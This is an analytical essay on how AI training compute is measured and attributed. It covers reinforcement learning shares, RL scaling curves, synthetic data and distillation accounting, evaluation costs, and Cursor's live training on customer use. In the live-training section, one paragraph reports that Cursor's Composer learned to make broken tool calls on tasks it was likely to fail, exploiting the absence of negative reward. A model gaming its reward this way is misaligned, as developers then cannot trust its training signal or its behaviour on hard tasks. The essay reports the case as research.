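The highest shares come from Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding models, called Composer. Digital Applied, a marketing firm that summarised Cursor's announcement of Composer 1.5 in February 2026, reports that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pre-training.

Cursor built its next two models on Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) shows the division of compute in a chart. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads the chart as 85% for Cursor's own training and 7.5% each for Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. On that reading, Cursor would have used almost six times as much compute as Moonshot had put into the starting model.

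The 85% includes continued pre-training as well as reinforcement learning. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the previous model in two phases, first continued pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code and then asynchronous reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5 also went through both phases. Continued pre-training is ordinary text prediction and counts as training by any definition, so the disputed share could be much smaller than 85%.

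Reinforcement learning can also take up a large share of a model's training compute without using a large amount. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, fewer than DeepSeek-V3, so the same reinforcement learning run would be much smaller relative to the pre-training of a bigger model. Cursor and SpaceXAI are now training a significantly larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. For that model, the ratio of reinforcement learning to pre-training compute could be lower even if reinforcement learning uses more compute than before.

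The table lists the figures in the units their sources used.

| Model | Compared with pre-training | Unit | Rollouts included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.8% | GPU-hours | Apparently |
| DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero and example answers | 5.5% | GPU-hours | Apparently |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% | FLOP, estimated from GPU-hours | Apparently |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% | FLOP, estimated from tokens | No |
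| DeepSeek-V3.2, all post-training | Over 10% | "Cost" | Unknown |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | Unspecified compute | Unknown |
| Composer 1.5, all post-training | Over 100% | Unspecified compute | Unknown |
| Composer 2.5, with continued pre-training | About 570% | Unspecified compute | Unknown |

The trend is clearly upwards, but the entries above 10% are also the ones with the vaguest units.

### Ord's reading of the OpenAI charts

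How much further the share rises depends partly on how much the added compute improves models. Ord concluded from OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning scales poorly, with developers needing about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

The main evidence is the chart from o1's launch, whose two graphs plot accuracy on AIME against training compute and against inference compute per question. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and span a factor of about 100. OpenAI removed the numbers from the original axes, but a later version with relative values confirmed the span. Over that range, more training compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, and more inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%.

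The points lie close to straight lines, with each tenfold increase in compute adding 30 percentage points for inference and about 16 for training. Ord rounds the training slope to half the inference slope. If 100-fold more inference takes a model from 20% to 80%, the same gain through training then takes four tenfold steps instead of two, or 10,000-fold more compute. Without the rounding, the o1 graph gives a factor of about 4,300. The o3 chart, on which accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute, gives about 7,400. The charts agree reasonably well, but they cover one company's models on versions of one test.

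Ord also compared how many tokens models needed to reach the same accuracy. o3 needed about a third as many as o1, which fits the rule that ten times more training is worth about three times more inference. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other tests. That would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but Ord had no figure for GPT-5's training and inferred the increase from the pattern.

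Reinforcement learning's poor scaling didn't matter much while it used little compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount. Once the two stages use equal compute, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training amount, which is 5.5 times as much. In November 2025 Ord expected at most one or two more jumps in reinforcement learning that would add little to total compute. Ord also estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. This estimate has much weaker support because it multiplies the result from the charts by a rough conversion rate between inference and pre-training compute from other research.

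### Does training help at a fixed answer length?

Ord argues more broadly that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer reasoning, which raises the cost of each use. The evidence is a comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model that Ord believes it came from. On hard problems from a mathematics benchmark, the reasoning model scored 6 percentage points higher with answers as long as the older model's. Answers up to 30 times as long added another 28 points. The two gains were 4 and 45 points on a mock version of AIME, and 9 and 15 points on a set of graduate-level science questions.

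The data came from Ho and Berg's Epoch AI report *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which likewise found that o1 didn't need much more training compute than its predecessor. They attributed about half of the gain to training. They took the gain that remained with the reasoning model's thinking switched off as the effect of training alone, but even in that mode its answers were about twice as long as the older model's.

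Other researchers thought Ord undervalued training. Dan Hendrycks argued that training makes models much better at the same token budget. Josh You argued that the jump in answer length was a one-off and that further gains would come from more reinforcement learning. The Sonnet comparison can't test Josh You's claim about further gains, because it only measures the step from no reasoning training to some. The o1 and o3 curves are better evidence for that claim. If o3 needs a third of the tokens to reach the same accuracy, training did improve results at a fixed answer length, but it took a tenfold increase in training compute.

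Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference is often cheaper for problems a model can already solve. But reinforcement learning also lets models complete tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, so for those tasks the training has no equivalent in inference compute. *Composer 2 Technical Report* offers some support for the idea that training adds new abilities. During Composer 2's training, the average success rate rose, and so did the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeded. If training had only made the model more consistent at problems it could already solve, the second measure should have stayed roughly flat.

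Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure itself. The figure is based on slopes read from a few points, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget, so later training methods probably get more out of the same compute.

Longer answers may cause part of the poor slope. If the model's answers grow in proportion to the number of updates, as R1-Zero's roughly did, each update uses more compute than the one before, and a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many updates. In that case, if accuracy rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in updates, it rises by only half that amount with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer who kept answers short would avoid this, but might lose the benefits of long reasoning.

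### A controlled study

The OpenAI charts combine the effects of method, data and model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, varied these separately in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. For a fixed model and data set, they described the success rate R after compute C with an S-shaped curve:

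R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing methods into a recipe called ScaleRL, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and found that results over the next 50,000 followed it closely. The whole run took about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, but used newer chips and a much smaller model.

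Different methods had different ceilings, so a method that looked better in a short run could fall behind in a long one. In an early version of the recipe, computing the last layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with a margin of error of about 0.02. Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. Increasing the limit on response length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

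These results make it risky to extend Ord's straight lines. Ord presumes that they are the middle of an S-curve, and beyond the middle each tenfold increase in compute adds less. The slope in the middle can also vary. By the formula, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute, which is only 4 times as much for the full ScaleRL recipe, where B was about 2. That factor isn't directly comparable to Ord's 10,000, because 60% of the possible gain here is at most 37 percentage points and the test problems closely resembled the training problems. Still, it supports Epoch AI's doubt that one company's early curves represent reinforcement learning in general.

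Part of ScaleRL's efficiency comes from measuring compute in GPU-hours. One of Khatri and colleagues' main improvements was a more efficient asynchronous set-up, which makes the curve steeper in GPU-hours even if each sample takes as many FLOP as before. The study also found that a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that the smaller model used, so the amount of reinforcement learning a model needs depends on how much compute its developer used for pre-training.

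### What outsiders can know about closed models

For closed models, the public evidence consists mostly of ratios and slopes. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute about tenfold between o1 and o3, and accuracy kept rising with it, but no absolute amount is public for either model. As You points out, nobody outside OpenAI knows how it measures training compute for reasoning models, so the tenfold figure may or may not include rollouts that were never used in an update.

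Outsiders infer the ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pre-training compute from indirect evidence. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* states that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from post-training alone. If so, the pre-training total stayed fixed while reinforcement learning grew, and the ratio rose with each release. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Both views could be right, since reinforcement learning could grow tenfold from a small base and still use less compute than pre-training. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pre-training, so the ratio could now move in either direction.

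Even an exact ratio for a finished model would cover only a small part of a developer's research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. These shares are based on dollars and have wide margins of error. The rest of the money paid for experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data, and none of the three companies has said how much of that money was spent on generating samples.

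## When one model writes another's training data, whose compute is it?

Developers have not settled on an answer, and the one they choose can change a model's reported compute more than fiftyfold. In reinforcement learning, a model usually learns from its own rollouts, so generation and updates belong to the same run. With synthetic data and distillation, generation and training are often separate. The model that generates the text may belong to another company, and many later models may train on that text.

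*Synthetic data* is training text that a model wrote, rewrote or filtered. *Distillation* means training a *student* model on the outputs or output probabilities of a *teacher*. The two overlap, for example, when a student trains on a stronger model's written answers.

### Which model runs, and how often

The simplest pipeline rewrites web pages. A generator model reads a page and an instruction, such as to turn the page into questions and answers, and writes a new version. It runs once for every combination of page and instruction. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used four such instructions to build FinePhrase, a dataset from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data. The model used them to turn pages into maths problems, lists of frequently asked questions, tables and tutorials.

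The generator has to process the source page before it can produce a new version, and both steps take about 2N FLOP per token. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the source pages averaged 1,243 tokens and the rewritten ones 708. Counting only the rewritten tokens would therefore understate the FLOP by a factor of about 2.8, unless the software processes each page once and reuses the result for several versions. The error is smaller in GPU-hours because GPUs process input tokens much more efficiently than they generate output tokens.

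Other pipelines generate problems and solutions. For one of the datasets in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles. It then used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, to write a question about each statement, given its context.

The company PleIAs added another stage when it made its SYNTH dataset. According to *It's All Training* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote examples that PleIAs used to fine-tune much smaller models. One of the small models then wrote questions about passages from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and another wrote the reasoning and the answers. Gemini wrote only 133 million tokens, while the finished dataset has almost 80 billion.

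Developers often generate several answers to each problem and keep only those that pass a check. If one answer in ten passes, the generator runs ten times for each answer kept. If a judge model does the checking, it must read every candidate. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), writing one dataset with Llama 3.1 8B took 297 million input and output tokens and cost $15.56. Judging the pairs of answers that survived an earlier filter took 2.27 billion tokens on a model four times as large and cost $1,052.67. At 2N FLOP per token, judging used about 31 times as many FLOP as writing.

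A small dataset can take a lot of generation to produce. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs in one stage of Qwen3's reinforcement learning, but Patel and AJ point out that each question had to be new to the model and difficult but within its reach. Finding such questions takes repeated attempts by a model, and the 4,000 pairs don't include the rejected questions. However, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes many pipelines that never verify the final answer.

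In another form of distillation, the teacher processes existing text instead of generating new text. It produces a probability for every possible next token, and the student learns to match those probabilities. The teacher makes one forward pass over every token the student trains on. If the student trains on the text again, the teacher has to run again too, unless the developer stored its probabilities the first time.

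*On-policy distillation* reverses the roles: the student writes and the teacher grades. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains the reason for doing this. A student that learns only from a teacher's text sees only the situations that the teacher gets into, so after an early mistake of its own it is on unfamiliar ground. The method has three steps:

- The student writes an attempt, at 2N_S FLOP per token, where N_S is its number of active parameters.
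- The teacher reads the attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token, at 2N_T FLOP.
- The student trains on these scores, at 6N_S FLOP, and becomes more likely to choose tokens that the teacher finds probable.

The total is 8N_S + 2N_T per token. With an 8-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the two models use the same amount of compute. Thinking Machines reports almost equal totals for models of these sizes, 8.2 × 10^19 FLOP for the student and 8.4 × 10^19 for the teacher.

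Several developers use this method to combine specialised models. In *Motif 3* (2026), the student wrote one attempt per prompt and one of seven specialist teachers scored it. Nvidia used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) runs the teachers on the same GPUs that train the student, loading one teacher at a time. A log of GPU-hours by machine would therefore record those teachers' forward passes as training.

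### A teacher with 500 billion active parameters

Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens. Writing them takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP. A student model with 30 billion active parameters that trains once on all of the text uses 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If its developer keeps only the best tenth of the text, training uses 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Writing the text takes about 6 times as much compute as training in the first case and about 56 times as much in the second.

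In general, leaving out reading and judging,

generation ÷ training = N_T / (3 × N_S × k)

where k is the number of tokens the student trains on for every token generated. Going through the best tenth four times gives k = 0.4 and a ratio of about 14. The ratio is less than 1 if the student trains once on everything and has more than a third as many active parameters as the teacher.

This example is at the high end for compute because generators for web text can be very small. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, a 1.2-billion-parameter student did slightly better with data from a 1-billion-parameter generator than with data from a 27-billion-parameter generator in the same family. The students had at most 6.2 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. A more complicated instruction also worked better with a 4-billion-parameter generator. A strong teacher seems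 to matter more for reasoning and long tasks with tools. *K2-Horizon* reports that its models improved when their fine-tuning data came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3.

### What real projects report

Most published accounts give token counts, and some also name the generator, which together are enough for a rough estimate of compute. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that Nvidia generated 1.8 trillion tokens with Mistral NeMo 12B. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports 2.1 trillion new tokens, made by applying five instructions to medium-high-quality web pages. The generator was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters. Chip-time figures are available for FinePhrase, SYNTH and REWIRE, an earlier dataset that Niklaus and colleagues used for comparison.

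| Dataset | Generator | Tokens | H100-hours | FLOP for writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | 14,700 | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | About 352,000 | 5.6 × 10^22 |
| SYNTH | Several fine-tuned models | Almost 80 billion | 6,145 | 4.4 × 10^21 (PleIAs' estimate from chip time) |
| Nemotron-H web data | Mistral NeMo 12B | 1.8 trillion | – | 4.3 × 10^22 |
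| Nemotron 3 Nano rewritten pages | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.1 trillion | – | 1.3 × 10^22 |

Except for SYNTH, the last column is 2 × active parameters × tokens generated, which leaves out the compute for reading the input. REWIRE used 34 times as many FLOP as FinePhrase, though only 24 times as many GPU-hours, and produced fewer tokens. In the FinePhrase run, each chip generated about 9,200 tokens per second, or around 3% of an H100's peak FLOP per second. That is a tenth of the utilization PleIAs reached when training its 600-million-parameter model. The gap between generation and training is similar in reinforcement learning.

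Rewriting adds little compute when the student is large, as Nvidia's figures show. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion active parameters, so training it once on text from Qwen3-30B-A3B takes about 55 times as many FLOP as writing the text. For Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 3 billion active parameters like its generator, training takes 3 times as many. If rewriting shortened the source pages as much as it did in the megadocs study, the compute for reading them could bring the generator's total close to that of training Nano on the rewritten text.

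*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports the same tendency in GPU-hours, and also counts the GPU-hours used to train the generator by reinforcement learning. Training and running the generator took 26.7% of the total for a student with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion.

The largest of these projects is also the hardest to estimate. Arcee, which makes the Trinity models, relied on another company, DatologyAI, for all its pre-training data. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, but the report's description of the data doesn't include which model generated them or how much compute it used. A model with 3 billion active parameters would need about 5 × 10^22 FLOP to generate 8 trillion tokens, and one with 70 billion would need about 10^24.

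DeepSeek's distilled models are the best-known example of smaller models trained on a reasoning model's output. DeepSeek made them by training existing open models on 800,000 examples from R1. Thinking Machines reports that Qwen2.5-7B then scored 55.5% on AIME and Qwen2.5-14B scored 69.7%. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so generating the examples took about 1.8 times as many FLOP as training the 7B model on them once, and about 0.9 times as many as training the 14B model on them once. These estimates exclude the compute used to generate any rejected answers.

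DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to create R1's fine-tuning data. That figure probably covers the 800,000 examples. If it does, generating them took little compute compared with training the teacher, because pre-training the underlying V3 model took more than 500 times as many GPU-hours.

Trial runs add to these totals. Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens in their experiments, more than twice the size of FinePhrase. PleIAs logged 16,044 GPU-hours for the whole SYNTH project, including training its models, but only 6,145 went into the final dataset. Niklaus and colleagues put SYNTH at about 4,000 GPU-hours, perhaps because they were referring to an earlier version.

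### Why the compute is hard to assign

Several models often train on the same dataset. Arcee's two smaller Trinity models trained on the same 10 trillion tokens, which included an earlier model's dataset. Developers may not know how many models will train on a dataset when they generate it.

Once a synthetic dataset is published, any number of models can train on it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists 499.5 billion tokens of question-and-answer pairs from Nvidia, used twice, which make up 4.3% of the training mix. The model's developers used no compute to generate these pairs. They also couldn't calculate exactly how much compute the generation took without knowing which model wrote the pairs, how long the source pages were and how many samples were rejected.

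The chain can be longer, as when *EngGPT2* (2026) used a dataset that Nvidia had generated with models from Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset has to comply with the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, so the licence terms show which models wrote the data, but not how much compute those models used.

Another problem is whether to count discarded samples. In the 500-billion-parameter example, the student is not trained on nine tenths of the generated text. Leaving that text out would reduce the generation figure from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP. But the developer had to generate the whole set to find the best tenth, so the discarded text contributed to the quality of the rest.

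Discarded samples may also be used later. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) proposes training a student on rollouts saved from the teacher's reinforcement learning, instead of having the finished teacher write a new set. Even wrong answers are useful, since the student can learn from pairs of right and wrong answers. A count that excludes discarded samples would have to change if a developer later trained a model on them.

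A developer that buys outputs through another company's interface knows how many tokens it received but usually not how many active parameters the model used to generate them. The seller knows the compute but may not know that the text became training data, especially if its terms forbid that use. The seller will normally record the work as serving, so if the buyer counts only its own chips, no one records it as training. PleIAs, for example, left its Gemini calls out of its GPU-hours. The omission is probably small, because even if Gemini used a trillion active parameters per token, generating the 133 million tokens would have taken only about 6% as many FLOP as PleIAs estimates for the final dataset. The omission would be much larger for a developer that bought the training text itself.

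The teacher's own training is potentially the largest item. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for distillation from output probabilities that makes the choice explicit. With the approximations used here, it becomes

total = 6 × N_S × D_S + a × 2 × N_T × D_S + b × 6 × N_T × D_T

D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The first term is the compute for the student's training, the second is for the teacher's forward passes, and the third is for the teacher's training. The factors a and b can each take any value from 0, which leaves its item out, to 1, which counts it in full.

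Whether distillation looks efficient depends on b. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and used the results to predict the best student for a given total compute. If a teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary training up to a compute threshold that rose with the size of the student. If the total included the teacher's training, ordinary training always gave the better student. For students above about 10 billion parameters and totals above 10^25 FLOP, the best split gave about a third of the compute to each term. This extrapolates well beyond the experiments, but it suggests that leaving out the teacher could understate the compute by two thirds.

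### Full, shared and marginal attribution

*Full* attribution counts all the compute used to generate a dataset toward each model that trains on it. *Shared* attribution divides that compute among those models. *Marginal* attribution counts only the compute the developer had to add for the student model in question, so data that already existed adds nothing.

The table shows how the three rules apply to the 30-billion-parameter student if five students use the same text and the teacher's original training used 30 trillion tokens and 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

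| Rule | Student trains on all the text | Student trains on the best tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, text already exists | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Shared equally among five students | 3.8 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Full | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Full, including the teacher's training | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

Full attribution is best suited to judging what a model might be able to do, because a student learns as much from a dataset whether or not four other models also trained on it. A student's total also stays the same when someone else reuses the data. But the totals of different models can't be added up, because the sum for five students would include 5 × 10^25 FLOP for text that took 10^25 FLOP to write.

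Including the teacher's training multiplies the double counting. A student trained with little compute on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would inherit the frontier model's entire total, and so would its own students. The chain has no obvious end. Nvidia used Qwen3 to write training data, and Qwen3 had learned from a lot of synthetic text, according to Patel and AJ. Counting all of the teacher's compute also doesn't account for how much the student takes from its teacher. Few people would consider a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 of R1's answers equivalent to R1. Regulators face the same difficulty, and the EU has rules on both synthetic data and parent models.

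Shared attribution avoids double counting, so it suits estimates of an industry's total compute or energy use. PleIAs chose it for SYNTH and divided the 6,145 GPU-hours equally among the four models it had trained. The 600-million-parameter model received 1,536 hours, in addition to 843 for its own pre-training. Other divisions are just as defensible. The same model would receive about 1,660 hours if the total were divided in proportion to training tokens, or about 2,620 if it were divided in proportion to training FLOP.

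The shares also change over time. PleIAs notes that each further model trained on the published dataset reduces the share of the others, so the compute attributed to a model could fall years after its release. If every model counted equally, a developer could lower a large model's total by training several tiny ones on the same data. Nobody can list all the users of a public dataset, so the shares would cover only known users.

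Marginal attribution measures how much more compute a developer would need to train this student, or how much a newcomer would need to build a similar model once the data is public. Its weakness is that the result depends on the order of events. If a company generates the text for its first student and then trains an identical second one, the first student's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the second's is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company had generated the text for some other purpose, neither total would include the compute used to generate it.

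The marginal rule sometimes includes the teacher's training compute. Moonshot would have trained Kimi K3 whether or not the K2-Horizon models learned from it, so Kimi K3's training adds nothing to their marginal compute. But Nvidia trained specialised teachers to combine them in Nemotron 3 Ultra, so their specialised training counts toward that model's compute under any of the three rules.

The attribution rule determines whether the SYNTH model took more compute than a model trained on ordinary text. PleIAs trained an otherwise identical 600-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, which took about 945 GPU-hours including post-training. Under full attribution, the SYNTH model took 6,988 hours, more than seven times as many. PleIAs' shared figure of 2,379 hours is about two and a half times the Wikipedia model's total, while the marginal figure of 843 is below it.

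Thinking Machines found a similar dependence when it compared on-policy distillation with training on more text from a teacher. On-policy distillation needed about a ninth of the FLOP if the teacher's text already existed, and about a thirtieth if someone still had to generate it. The figure for training on more text is an extrapolation, not a measurement. Both methods started from a student that had already trained on 400,000 examples from a teacher. Counting that shared first stage for both methods reduces the advantage to about 3.4 times if the additional text already exists and 4.4 times if it doesn't.

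## When do evaluations, product use and internal agents count as training?

Evaluations, answers to customers and agents' research work clearly count as training only if the developer ran the model to change a model's weights and the weights did change as a result. Many uses meet only one of these conditions. Developers generate rollouts for training, but they also run models to test them, serve customers and help with research, and part of that compute still affects a model's weights.

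Two questions help to sort the cases:

- *Effect*: would the model's weights differ without this compute?
- *Purpose*: was changing the weights the reason for using the compute at the time?

| Use of the model | Effect on weights? | Purpose at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Test that only reports a score | No | No |
| Test that selects a checkpoint or data mix | Yes, if the result changes the choice | Yes |
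| Test whose transcripts later become training data | Yes, in a later model | No |
| Customer answer that the developer stores and later trains on | Yes, in a later model | No |
| Customer answer in a live training loop | Yes | In part |
| Agent writing training code | Often | Usually |

Conversely, compute can be intended for training but have no effect on it, as when a developer generates synthetic training data and never uses it.

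### Why evaluations have become expensive

An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores the results. Older evaluations needed one short answer per question, but evaluations of *agents*, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, need a complete rollout for every attempt. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project that runs agents on standard tests, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts with nine models and nine benchmarks. The average was less than $2 per rollout, but a single pass through one of the benchmarks cost up to $2,829.

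Repeating an evaluation to test an agent's reliability multiplies the cost. On a customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% if it has to succeed eight times in a row. Running the leaderboard's whole programme eight times would cost about $320,000.

Tasks are also getting longer. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) doubled the time limit of an earlier benchmark to three hours and scored 1,145 runs by 15 models. A shorter limit would have missed many successes, since 42% of the solutions came after the first hour. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that long AI research and development tasks cost a mean of $3.90 to $89.90 each, depending on the model. These figures exclude discounts for input the software has already processed, so actual costs may be lower.

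Developers test a model many times before they release it. One pass through the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and *EarlyEval* (2026) describes development cycles with dozens of passes. For small models, tests can use more compute than pre-training. The Pythia project, for example, released 154 checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) for each of 16 models, or 2,464 in total.

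For large models, evaluation is usually a small part of the total. Running the leaderboard's nine benchmarks eight times cost an average of $36,000 per model. At that rate, testing 100 checkpoints would cost $3.6 million, almost two thirds of DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for its V3 run. But that compares list prices, which include the seller's margin, with the rental price of chips, and few developers would test every checkpoint so thoroughly. On older question-and-answer benchmarks, researchers could reduce the compute 100- to 200-fold and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best reduction so far is 2- to 3.5-fold.

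### Scores, selection and transcripts

A test that only produces a score neither improves the model nor is meant to, and the EU excludes purely diagnostic evaluations from cumulative training compute. This remains true when the test involves backward passes. In MLE-Bench, an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions and trains models for them, which takes 1,800 GPU-hours. Classifying compute by operation would count much of this work as training, even though the agent's own weights never change.

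Evaluations used for selection are different because their purpose is to get better weights, even though they do no backward pass and none of their text enters the training data. A developer may test several checkpoints and release the best, or train small models on different mixes of data and use the best mix for the main run. Evolution strategies also improve a model by comparing candidates without a backward pass.

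A practical rule is to count a test as training if the developer ran it to choose between candidate models. Counting only tests that changed the released weights would exclude a test that confirmed the checkpoint the developer would have released anyway, even though it took just as much compute. Counting every test that *could* change the weights makes more sense, but it would include most tests before release, because most developers would retrain a model after a sufficiently bad score.

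An evaluation can become training later if a developer trains a model on its transcripts. An agent evaluation includes a task, a complete attempt and a score, all of which reinforcement learning uses. The benchmark by Li and colleagues also awards partial credit for progress, and a largely automated process creates most of its new tasks from working software. A developer could use the same set-up to train agents.

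Developers have a good reason not to train on a benchmark they still rely on, since the model's later scores would no longer show how well it handles unfamiliar tasks. They have less reason to avoid training on old or internal tests, whose transcripts they already have. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* urges evaluators to publish detailed logs so that others needn't repeat the same tests. Another company could also train on those logs, and the evaluator might never find out that its compute helped to train a model.

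### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor trains its coding model Composer on the answers it gives to customers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer, and its software records how users respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
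3. The trainer uses the rewards to update the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its evaluations to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users and the cycle starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The short cycle also avoids most of the problem of stale data in asynchronous training. Cursor repeats its evaluations for every new version and uses the results to decide which weights customers get.

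RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* shows a simple way to turn a user's response into a reward without needing a person or judge model to grade the output. In this open reproduction of live training for code completion, the editor records a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds.

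Cursor first used live training for its completion model, Tab. It reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues compared versions on live users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, but Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these small changes.

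The answers given to customers therefore affected the weights, but they served more than one purpose. The customer would have received an answer whether or not Cursor trained on it. Cursor also deploys new versions partly because it needs fresh samples from them. During a live comparison, a single answer can serve a customer, help evaluate a version and become a training sample.

To estimate how much compute is in dispute, suppose a model with 30 billion active parameters generates 2 billion tokens per cycle and trains on them once. Generating the tokens takes 2 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and the update takes three times as much. At four cycles a day for a year, the updates use 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP and the served answers use 1.8 × 10^23. Both totals are small next to the pre-training compute of a large model, but they keep growing while the product is in use, so the model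 has no final training total during that time.

Answers served to customers but left out of training are harder to classify. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers generate rollouts only to get training data, even if they discard some of them, whereas customers needed these answers anyway. But leaving answers out can affect the weights. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by adding the served answers with broken calls to the training data as negative examples.

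In a live training loop, a company knows within hours whether an answer was used for training. If it instead stores conversations and trains a successor on them a year later, answers that were ordinary serving when generated become training samples. The successor's training total may then include compute that the company has already reported as inference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would record such traffic as a "trained on" part of customer serving. Under marginal attribution, the stored answers would add nothing to the successor's total, since the text already existed.

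### Agents that help with research

AI companies also run agents to write code, monitor training runs and solve technical problems for their own researchers. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which cites OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

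This use is growing fast. OpenAI's previous report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), put the median at just over $600 a day in mid-August. The fourfold rise fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

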